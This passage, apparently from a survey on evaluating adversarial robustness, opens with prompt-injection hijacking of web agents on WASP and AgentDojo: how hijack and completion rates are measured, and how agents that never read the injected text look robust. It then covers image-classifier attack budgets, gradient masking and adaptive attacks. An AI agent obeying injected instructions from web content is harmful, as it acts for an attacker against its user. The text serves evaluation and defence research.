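Utility under attack does not reveal this kind of incompetence in WASP, because the user tasks are deliberately easy, such as adding a thumbs-up to a post, while many of the attacker's goals take several steps. GPT-4o completed 82% of the easy tasks while under attack but only 19% of a more varied set of ordinary tasks on the same two kinds of site. Giving the agent the attacker's task as if it came from the user is a better check on competence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026)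 notes that *AgentDojo* allows for this. If an agent has an ASR of 16% and completes 20% of the same tasks when a user asks for them, a rough estimate of its hijack rate is $0.16/0.20=80\%$. The estimate will be off if the agent refuses some of these tasks when asked openly, or if it does worse at them during another task.

Newer agents are much better at long computer tasks, so incompetence protects them less than it protected the agents of early 2025. On WASP, o1 finished a larger share of the attacks it fell for than the weaker models did. An agent that was as easy to hijack as o1 in its worse setup, but completed 90% of the attacker's tasks, would have an ASR of 77%. ASR need not rise as agents improve, because better models may also be harder to hijack, and a large public prompt-injection competition in 2026 found only a weak link between capability and robustness. A competent agent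 can also have a low ASR. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that a basic agent was still vulnerable on WASP, while its own design, Prudentia, blocked every attack and completed more of the users' tasks.

An agent may also escape an attack because it never reads the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that one of WASP's user tasks, posting a stock comment on a problem report, can be done without reading the report, which contains the injection. An agent that skips the report looks robust on that task but may not be robust on one that requires careful reading. How much of a page the agent sees also depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to the browser, and *Harness Matters* (2026) says that findings about web agents are often tied to particular agents. Evaluators should therefore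 record whether the injected text reached the model, and exclude runs where it did not when estimating how often the model obeys it.

Published work does not always distinguish hijacking from completion. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP as finding "attack success rates between 16% and 86%", but those are WASP's hijack rates. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* also counts a hijacking as a success, but it says so and gives caution as the reason. For the o1 agent in its worse setup, the ASR is 86% if hijacking counts as success and 17% if only completion does.

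## Fixing the size and kind of attack

Changing only the perturbation budget, the limit on how much an attacker may alter each input, can reverse the ranking of two image classifiers. The kind of alteration matters too, because the usual distances are poor measures of some changes, such as warping or recolouring a picture.

### Measuring the size of a change

A CIFAR10 photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these to run from 0 to 1. Image files store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, so budgets often come as fractions such as 8/255, meaning eight steps of brightness. If an attack changes the numbers by $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$, the common distances are

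$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\delta_j^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_j|\delta_j|.$$

The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The $L_2$ distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, so an attacker can make a big change to a few values or small changes to many. The table lists the budgets that Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) give in *MultiRobustBench* for the defences they tested.

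| Distance | What it measures | Usual CIFAR10 budget | Size of a change of 8/255 to every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | Largest change to any value | 8/255, or 0.031 | 0.031 |
| $L_2$ | Euclidean distance | 0.5 | 1.74 |
| $L_1$ | Sum of all the changes | 2000/255, or 7.84 | 96.4 |

An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the usual $L_\infty$ budget. The Euclidean size of that change is

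$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74,$$

about three and a half times the usual $L_2$ budget. Conversely, an attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 can spend it all on one value and change it by half its full range, about 16 times what the $L_\infty$ budget allows. Neither budget contains the other, so 70% robust accuracy under $L_\infty$ and 70% under $L_2$ are results from different tests.

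Robustness under one distance guarantees a little robustness under another. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the inequalities, which for these two distances are $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{N}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$. When $N=3072$, a classifier that withstands every $L_2$ change up to 0.5 must also withstand every $L_\infty$ change up to $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or 2.3/255. One that withstands every $L_\infty$ change up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand $L_2$ changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual budget. Real classifiers may withstand much larger changes, but testing is needed to find out.

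For a linear classifier, which divides the inputs with a flat boundary, changing the distance measure only rescales the attack budget. Göpfert and colleagues show that this is not true of curved boundaries. They placed points at an $L_2$ distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic boundary. The $L_2$ error jumps from zero to 100% at a budget of 1, while the $L_\infty$ error on the same points rises in steps.

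The choice of distance measure can also reverse a ranking of trained networks. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compares two CIFAR10 classifiers trained with related methods, one to resist $L_2$ changes of 0.1 and the other to resist changes measured by several distances. The first classifier did better than the second against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 2/255, but worse against $L_2$ changes of up to 0.1, which it was trained to resist.

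### One budget or the whole curve

For each input, let $r_i$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, with $r_i=0$ if it is wrong already. Robust accuracy is then the share of inputs for which $r_i$ exceeds the budget:

$$\mathrm{Rob}_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[r_i>\varepsilon].$$

Plotting this for every $\varepsilon$ gives the robustness curve, which starts at the clean accuracy and never rises. A published score such as 48% at 8/255 is a single point on it. Some papers instead report the median $r_i$, the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. Carlini and colleagues recommend the median or mean for attacks with no budget, because such an attack should always succeed eventually, so its success rate would be 100% for every model.

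Suppose classifier A has 70% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 40% at 8/255, while classifier B has 62% and 48%. The last two rows of the table assume that accuracy falls linearly between the two budgets.

| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 4/255 | 70% | 62% | A |
| Accuracy at 8/255 | 40% | 48% | B |
| Median smallest successful change | 6.7/255 | 7.4/255 | B |
| Average accuracy from 4/255 to 8/255 | 55% | 55% | Neither |

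The curves cross at 6/255. A is the better choice against an attacker who can't go beyond 4/255, and B against one who can go to 8/255, so a team that picks its budget after seeing the results can also choose which model wins. The average doesn't show this difference at all. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) points out that averages over the whole curve also depend on clean accuracy, so they don't fairly compare models whose clean accuracy differs.

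Risse and colleagues found crossings like this in practice when they ran the same attack on five small CIFAR10 networks that had the same design but were trained differently. The table shows their published error rates converted to accuracy.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
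| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several distances | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at a budget of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, though only by a point. Papers on CIFAR10 commonly use budgets in this range, so a paper could have reported any of the three columns as its main result. The attack was a standard one with default settings, and a stronger one might lower some of these curves more than others.

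Risse and colleagues also proved that there is no limit to how often such reversals can happen. For any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, they construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error rate under attack at every budget on the first list, and the other does at every budget on the second. The data lie on a line, with a wide gap between the two classes. One classifier has its boundary at the left edge of the gap and the other at the right edge, so attacks within the budgets make each classifier misclassify only points from the class next to its boundary. Since the two error rates depend on different points, one can place the points so that the rates cross as often as required.

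Real classifiers don't necessarily behave this badly, and if two curves never cross, any budget where they differ gives the right ranking. But readers usually can't tell whether the curves cross. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, Risse and colleagues found that 12 reported results at a single budget and only five examined a wide range. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 benchmark of 16 defences against 15 attacks, already reported curves. Yet *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still describes robust accuracy at a fixed budget as the standard evaluation, and argues that the whole curve should be the main tool.

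Part of the reason is the amount of computation needed. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change gives the whole curve in one run, since the evaluator only has to sort the distances the attack finds. An attack designed to maximize damage within a fixed budget needs a new run for every budget, or a search on every image. With either kind of attack, the measured curve is only an upper bound on the true one.

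The curve can also show that a defence only works up to the budget its developers planned for. Risse and colleagues found that the error began rising at a different rate near the training budget on two sets of small greyscale images. They suggested this might mean that training had moved the decision boundaries just past that point. Testing such a model at exactly the training budget would overstate its robustness.

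### Attacks that the developers did not train for

Even a full curve covers only one kind of change. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR10 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Some attacks made $L_1$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ changes. Others shifted colours, moved pixels slightly, stretched parts of the picture, altered it in the compressed form that JPEG files use, or kept within a distance meant to match human vision. None of the models had trained against all nine kinds.

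Raw accuracy doesn't account for some attacks being harder than others, so Dai and colleagues divided each model's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a small network trained against that attack, then multiplied by 100. The best average score over the 180 attacks was 67.76. A model's worst-case score is its lowest result, and the best of these was 3.30. Dai and colleagues describe every model as worse than random guessing in the worst case.

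The model with the highest average score was trained on $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks with extra data, and had a clean accuracy of 88.87%. The model with the highest worst-case score was trained on the attack based on human vision, and had a clean accuracy of 72.47%. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, so a team tracking only the average would have kept training.

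The worst-case score is somewhat suspect because a single attack at a very high strength can decide it. The average is also doubtful because it treats attackers as equally likely to choose any of the 180 attacks. A developer who knows which kinds of change are plausible should look at the scores for those kinds. Attacks that stretch the picture were especially hard to resist, and the best average score against them was 38.48.

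Training harder against one kind of attack can make a model weaker against others. For *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models on photographs in 100 categories. They tested the models with six attacks that most of them had not trained against: $L_1$ changes, stretching, JPEG changes, and artificial fog, snow and visual noise. For each attack, they added up a model's accuracy at six attack sizes and divided the sum by the best total that training against that attack could achieve. The last column of the table averages this score over the six attacks. The budgets are on the paper's own scale.

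| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against $L_\infty$ | Score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, budget 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Increasing the $L_\infty$ training budget from 4 to 16 raised the score against $L_\infty$ attacks by 17 points but lowered the score against unforeseen attacks by almost five. Someone choosing by the $L_\infty$ score alone would pick the model with budget 16, even though the $L_2$ model in the last row does better on unforeseen attacks and clean accuracy.

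All the defended models in the table still did much better on the new attacks than the ordinary model, so their training carried over to some extent. The range of attack sizes also matters, because one $L_2$-trained model seemed to resist stretching when the distortions were small, but large distortions showed that it did not. In a later revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to have access to every attack their system will face, which is a good reason to reserve some attacks for testing only.

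### Changes that alter the right answer

The budget, which limits how much an attack may change an input, can be set too large. The formula for robust accuracy compares the model's answer on every altered input with the original label $y_i$, which assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. If a change does alter it, the formula counts the wrong answer as correct.

Risse and colleagues suggest judging a budget by the smallest distance between two images of different classes. In $L_\infty$, this distance was 0.88 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.27 for CIFAR10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. If two images are 0.07 apart, the image halfway between them is 0.035 from each, and no classifier can give it both labels. Perfect robustness is therefore impossible for the closest pair of traffic signs at a budget of about 9/255, which is close to the usual budget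 for CIFAR10. By the same test, a budget of 0.3 looks reasonable for MNIST, as Risse and colleagues say.

That check is too lenient. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes within the budget that make people read a digit differently but leave a model's answer unchanged. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples, because the model fails to react to a change that matters. They use the term sensitivity-based for the familiar kind, where the model reacts to a change that does not matter.

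Tramèr and colleagues' automated attack took a digit, found the most similar image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. They asked 40 people to label a mixture of altered and ordinary digits, and counted an attack as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. The automated attack succeeded on 21% of the digits with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, and on 37% with a budget of 0.4. The handmade changes succeeded 88% of the time with a budget of 0.4.

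One model had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4, meaning that for 87% of test images there is a mathematical proof that the model will keep the original label under any permitted change. On the 100 automated examples, the model kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people's labels only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the handmade examples, it agreed with the people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is no longer the right one for many of these images.

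When Tramèr and colleagues made models more robust in the usual sense, by training them with larger budgets, the models agreed with people less often on these examples. On the successful automated examples at a budget of 0.4, an undefended model agreed with people 51% of the time, while a defended model with 60% robust accuracy at that budget agreed 8% of the time.

These models could still do well on ordinary tests because MNIST is so tidy. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fair clue to whether a digit is an 8, and it still works after changes of 0.4. People don't recognise an 8 that way, though. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

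No budget fully avoids this as long as the distance measure doesn't match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original that was the same $L_2$ size as that change. The noise was almost invisible. A budget large enough to include the noise also includes the pineapple, so a model that has to give the same answer throughout the budget must call the pineapple a goldfinch. With a smaller budget, the model may fail on harmless noise.

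Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST, a much simpler task than most, because researchers had not yet achieved strong robustness on anything harder. Their results don't show how often the problem arises on photographs at ordinary budgets.

### Attack images that people also misread

Four years later, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provided some evidence on that. It reported a CIFAR10 model that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, at the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. This was about three points above the previous best. The model misclassified the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three people and GPT-4 then tried to label the attacked versions of those images.

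Bartoldson and colleagues accepted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, more than a quarter of the attack's apparent successes. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had made the image look like an object of the wrong class. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clear.

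Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. These 727 images, whose labels are doubtful, make up 7.27% of the test set, which is more than twice the improvement that set the new record. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set of attack images. Separately, they fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predict from these that models will also level off at around 90%, however much computing power developers use.

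The agreement between those two figures is suggestive, but the human figure is rough. All three people were members of the research team, and the estimate assumes that people would correctly label every image the model got right, which nobody checked. The 90% also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack was aimed at the model. The three people did about 25% better on the unaltered versions of the same pictures, which suggests that the attack caused much of the difficulty, but they saw those versions second and may have remembered some.

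The corrected score is also biased, because Bartoldson and colleagues removed invalid images only from the model's failures, which could only raise its accuracy. The 7,371 images counted as correct might include some where a permitted change alters what people see and the model wrongly keeps the old label, as in the digit experiments. A fairer correction would have people check a sample of both the failures and the images counted as correct for every model in the comparison, because the attack produces different images for each one.

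A gap of two or three points near the top of a leaderboard is thus weak evidence that one CIFAR10 model is more robust than another. Bad labels are much less likely to explain a gap of 20 points. The invalid images also make 100% the wrong target at this budget, since a model could reach it only by giving answers that people would reject.

### Why text has no agreed distance

Small pixel distances are an imperfect guide to whether an altered image still shows the same thing, but they mostly work when the attack budget is small enough. Text has no similar guide. Changed letters or words are easy to count, but the count doesn't reliably indicate whether the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" removes only three letters and can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a translation can change every word and preserve the meaning.

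A better distance formula is unlikely to solve this completely. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone with such a distance could label any new input correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

Budgets can still work for text when the threat model limits how much of a document the attacker writes. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) studies automated judges that read a response and decide whether it confirms a security finding. The budget is the share of the response that the attacker may write, with no limit on what that text says. The paper plots the rate of false confirmations as this share grows, leaving out cases that the judge got wrong without an attack. It labels a judge a "cliff" if most of the rise happens within a quarter of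 the tested range, and also searches for the smallest number of characters that fools each judge.

A person attacking a chat model usually has no original text to stay close to, so evaluators mostly limit the number of attempts, the attacker's access to the model's internals, or the money and computing time spent on the attack.

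## Checking that the attack was strong enough

A weak attack makes a system look more robust than it is. Even with an agreed distance measure and budget, the evaluator still has to find the most damaging change the budget permits. Evaluators have often settled on far less damaging changes, and several defences with published accuracies above 50% under attack fell to almost zero when other researchers attacked them properly.

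### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

An ordinary photograph has too many permitted versions to check them all, so evaluators usually cannot compute robust accuracy exactly. They can bound it from above with accuracy under attack and from below with certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof shows that no permitted change alters the system's correct answer.

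Every input with such a proof also counts towards robust accuracy, so certified accuracy cannot be the higher of the two. Robust accuracy in turn cannot exceed accuracy under attack, because an attack produces only one permitted version of each input, which may not be the worst. On the same test set, therefore,

$$\mathrm{Cert}_\varepsilon(f)\le\mathrm{Rob}_\varepsilon(f)\le\mathrm{Acc}_A(f).$$

The true robust accuracy lies between the share of inputs proven safe and the share that survived the attack. An input without a proof may still be safe, so better proofs can raise the first number. Better attacks can lower the second by breaking inputs that survived an earlier attack.

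Suppose that two systems have these results at the same budget. The numbers are invented.

| | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 40% | 65% |
| System B | 50% | 58% |

A has higher accuracy under attack, but B has higher certified accuracy. A's robust accuracy is between 40% and 65%, and B's is between 50% and 58%, so A could be up to 15 points ahead or up to 18 points behind. An attack that brought A's accuracy below 50% would show that B is more robust, while proofs covering more than 58% of A's inputs would show that A is.

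Most defences come without proofs, so the lower bound is zero and the ranges always overlap. Anyone who ranks two systems by accuracy under attack is therefore assuming that the attack came about equally close to the worst case on both. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between the attack's result and the worst case a model's "obscurity" to the attack. In terms of accuracy, it is $\mathrm{Acc}_A-\mathrm{Rob}_\varepsilon$. If system A's obscurity exceeds system B's by more than the seven points between their scores, B is more robust despite its lower score.

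Obscurity is as hard to compute as robust accuracy but easier to reason about. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the test would have found harmful inputs if the model had any.

### Certifying a classifier with randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain the proofs. It takes an ordinary classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, which adds random noise to a picture many times, has $f$ label each noisy copy and returns the most common label:

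$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ gives the leading label to a noisy copy. If an attacker changes the picture by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $\delta$ too. After a small move the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so $p$ cannot fall far. It falls fastest when a flat boundary separates the copies with the leading label from the rest and the attacker moves straight towards it. In that case $p$ drops to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The leading label keeps its majority as long as

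$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.25$, a picture whose leading label has $p=0.9$ is safe against $L_2$ changes up to 0.32. Certifying a picture at the usual CIFAR10 budget of 0.5 requires $f$ to give the same label to about 97.7% of the noisy copies, and that label must be correct.

The guarantee applies only to $g$, not to $f$ on its own. Evaluators estimate $p$ from thousands of noisy copies of each picture, so the certificate has a small stated chance of being wrong and takes a lot of computation. The guarantee also works much better for $L_2$ changes than for $L_\infty$ ones. The usual $L_\infty$ budget for CIFAR10 allows changes with an $L_2$ size of up to 1.74, and certifying against those with $\sigma=0.25$ would require $f$ to disagree on fewer than about two noisy copies in a trillion.

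With more noise, the proof can cover larger changes, but accuracy falls because $f$ has to recognise noisy pictures. With $\sigma=0.25$, the noise on a CIFAR10 picture typically has an $L_2$ size of about 14, or 28 times the 0.5 budget. Developers train $f$ on noisy pictures to reduce the loss of accuracy, but noise still removes detail that the classifier could have used.

Other methods, which Uesato and colleagues summarise, replace the search for the worst change with an easier problem. A computer can solve this problem exactly, and the answer bounds the true worst case. Developers then train the model so that the bound is close to the true worst case. With any of these methods, certified accuracy may be low simply because the proof technique is weak.

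### How gradient masking defeats an attack

Without a certificate, everything depends on the attack. The standard strong attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error, moves back inside the budget if the step went too far, and repeats. For $L_\infty$ changes, each step is

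$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the move back inside the budget.

PGD fails if the gradient doesn't point anywhere useful. Gradient-masking defences remove or scramble the gradient but leave the model's errors in place. Rounding the model's output scores, even very finely, is enough to do this. The score then changes in small steps and is flat between them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD stays where it started and the model appears robust, but an attacker who compares the scores of slightly different pictures can still find one that the model gets wrong.

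Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three ways in which defences produced this effect, and built an attack for each:

- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attack runs the real defence but calculates the gradient as if a similar, smooth function stood in its place. For JPEG, the stand-in can be a function that leaves the picture unchanged.
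- Some defences make random choices, such as resizing the picture by a random amount, so that the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attack averages the gradient over many runs.
- Some defences pass the picture through a long repeated calculation, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attack either uses a stand-in again or searches over different variables, chosen so that the gradient behaves.

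### What happened when researchers re-tested published defences

Uesato and colleagues re-tested five defences in 2018 and broke four. They mainly used an attack that does not use the gradient, but makes small random changes and measures how the model's scores respond. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all presented, without proof, as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues' new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

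Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested 13 defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. The table gives some results from the three studies. The "before" figures come from the original papers or repeats of their tests. Datasets and budgets differ between rows, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

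| Defence | Re-tested by | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards more typical ones | Uesato and colleagues | 75% | About 10% |
| A network trained to clean attacked pictures | Uesato and colleagues | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Uesato and colleagues | 36% | About 1% |
| Adversarial training | Uesato and colleagues | 47% | 47% |
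| Transforming the picture, for example by rebuilding it from clean patches | Athalye and colleagues | Over 60% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| k-winners-take-all plus adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.16% |
| Many classifiers combined by an error-correcting code | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | Under 5% |

The two 2018 studies support each other well. Both attacked PixelDefend, one without gradients and the other with approximate gradients, and reduced its accuracy to about 10% and 9%, respectively.

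Adversarial training is a useful control because the new attacks did not break it. Uesato and colleagues' gradient-free attack was slightly weaker than PGD. It left the model with 51% accuracy, and only 0.2% of the images were ones where it succeeded and PGD failed. Athalye's team could not disprove the original claims for adversarial training either. These results make it much less likely that the new attacks break any model regardless of its quality.

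Thermometer encoding shows how a weak attack can reverse a ranking. It converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, which blocks the ordinary gradient. Its published accuracy when combined with adversarial training was 80%, compared with about 47% for adversarial training alone. Under a stronger attack, the combination's accuracy fell to 30%, because the model had been trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a strong one. A developer relying on the published figures would have chosen the worse model.

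By 2020 most researchers knew about masked gradients. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence, had risen from almost none in 2017 to nearly all. Almost all of the 13 defences had been tested this way, but the tests were too weak, often because researchers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, stopped the attack too soon or given it the wrong goal.

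One of the 13, "The Odds are Odd", shows how an attack can fail because it has the wrong goal. It adds noise to a picture and flags the picture as an attack if the model's scores shift unusually. The detector catches both PGD, which produces pictures that the model misclassifies with unusually high confidence, and attacks that look for the smallest change, which produce pictures on the verge of changing label. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until the model's scores matched those of a real picture from another class. The detector's claimed detection rate was 71.4%, but it caught at most 17% of these attacks, and none after a further adjustment for the noise.

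Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so breaking all of them doesn't show that every defence of the period was worthless. Some of the ideas might work in another form. But the team chose the defences before seeing the results, and the developers of 12 accepted that the attacks worked, while those of the other one did not reply.

### Signs that an attack has failed

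Some test results are impossible, or nearly so, if the attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps | The longer attack has more chances to improve, so it has probably become stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can |
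| An attack with no limit on size succeeds less than 100% of the time | The attacker could replace the picture entirely |
| Random guessing finds successful changes that the gradient attack missed | The gradient is not guiding the search |
| A much larger budget does not raise the success rate | Every change allowed by the small budget is also allowed by the large one |

The easiest check is to run the attack for longer. Accuracy should fall with more steps and then level off. One defence that trained a varied group of models had a published accuracy of 48% after ten steps of PGD. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran 100 steps and reduced its accuracy to zero. Levelling off doesn't prove that the attack is strong, because an attack with no usable gradient levels off immediately. If extra steps make no difference from the start, the evaluator should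 try a different attack.

Published papers have contained several of these signs. Black-box examples reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A defence based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, which is half the pixel range and enough to turn every picture the same grey. A classifier must give identical grey pictures the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right on at most 10% of them. Accuracy above 10% could only come from a failure of the attack, yet the paper on the defence presented the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking.

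The list doesn't catch every problem. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the original tests of "The Odds are Odd", partly because the paper reported little beyond detection rates. Publishing accuracy at several budgets and step counts makes such problems easier for readers to spot.

### Detecting failed attacks automatically

Pintor's team turned warning signs like these into six automatic checks. The program looks for:

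- a gradient that is zero or impossible to calculate
- a loss that jumps when the picture barely changes
- an attack that found a successful change but returned a later, unsuccessful one
- a loss that was still improving when the attack stopped
- an attack that fools a simplified copy of the system but not the system itself
- an unlimited attack that fails

The third check revealed a fault in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries: the code returned the last image tried instead of the best one. In the original test of k-winners-take-all, a defence that deliberately makes the model's scores change abruptly, the attack found a successful change and then discarded it on 23% of the images.

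Pintor and colleagues re-ran the tests of seven defences, fixing the problems that the checks had found. They also tried two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. One used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the other used DLR, a loss that compares the model's raw scores. Each test used 100 images, so one percentage point is one image.

| Defence | Original test | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Corrected test |
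|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Changing only the attack's loss can reverse the ranking of two defences. With cross-entropy, accuracy under attack is 35% for k-winners-take-all and 3% for "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", but with DLR it is 28% and 68%. The corrected tests show that neither defence offers much robustness.

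None of the six checks flagged a problem for an undefended model (0% accuracy) or an adversarially trained one (48%), which is reassuring, though two models are a small sample. Most of the seven defences were already known to have flawed tests, so the study shows that the checks can detect familiar faults but doesn't measure how often they would miss new ones. Two of the fixes still need a person to redesign the attack's loss.

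The checks can show that a corrected test is still too weak. Two of them still indicated a problem with the test of k-winners-take-all after the correction lowered the defence's measured accuracy to 9%. Tramèr's team had reduced the accuracy of versions of that defence to 0% and 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes at each step, while the corrected test used 2,000.

### Combining attacks input by input

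Different attacks often succeed on different inputs, so evaluators should run several. They then need to combine the results for each input before averaging over the test set. For attacks $A_1,\dots,A_K$, the combined accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{1:K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{k}\mathbf{1}[f(A_k(x_i))=y_i].$$

When several attacks are run, an input counts as correct only if the model gets it right under all of them. The resulting accuracy is never higher than the accuracy under the strongest single attack. Both are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the combined figure is at least as close to the true value as the single-attack figure.

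In an invented example, two attacks each make system C fail on 30 of 100 pictures it had gotten right, and the two sets of 30 don't overlap. On system D, both attacks cause failures on the same 40 pictures.

| | Average ASR | ASR of the best single attack | Combined ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| System D | 40% | 40% | 40% |

An attacker who tries both attacks will beat C more often, even though C looks safer by the average and by the best single attack. The average only describes an attacker who picks one attack at random and sticks with it. With white-box access, the attacker can test both on a copy of the model and use whichever works.

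Testing a defence that makes random choices needs more care, because some errors during repeated attacks happen by chance. Tramèr and colleagues found that one such classifier mislabelled unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time. If each try has an independent 5% chance of an error, 20 tries with no attack will produce at least one error on about 64% of pictures. For two randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues also reported a stricter measure, which counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

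### The DEEPSEC dispute

Ling and colleagues (2019) used their DEEPSEC platform to run 16 attacks against 13 defended models in a systematic comparison. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) argues that the results are misleading. He objects, among other things, that the attacks took no account of the defences, that the code was faulty, and that results were averaged over attacks.

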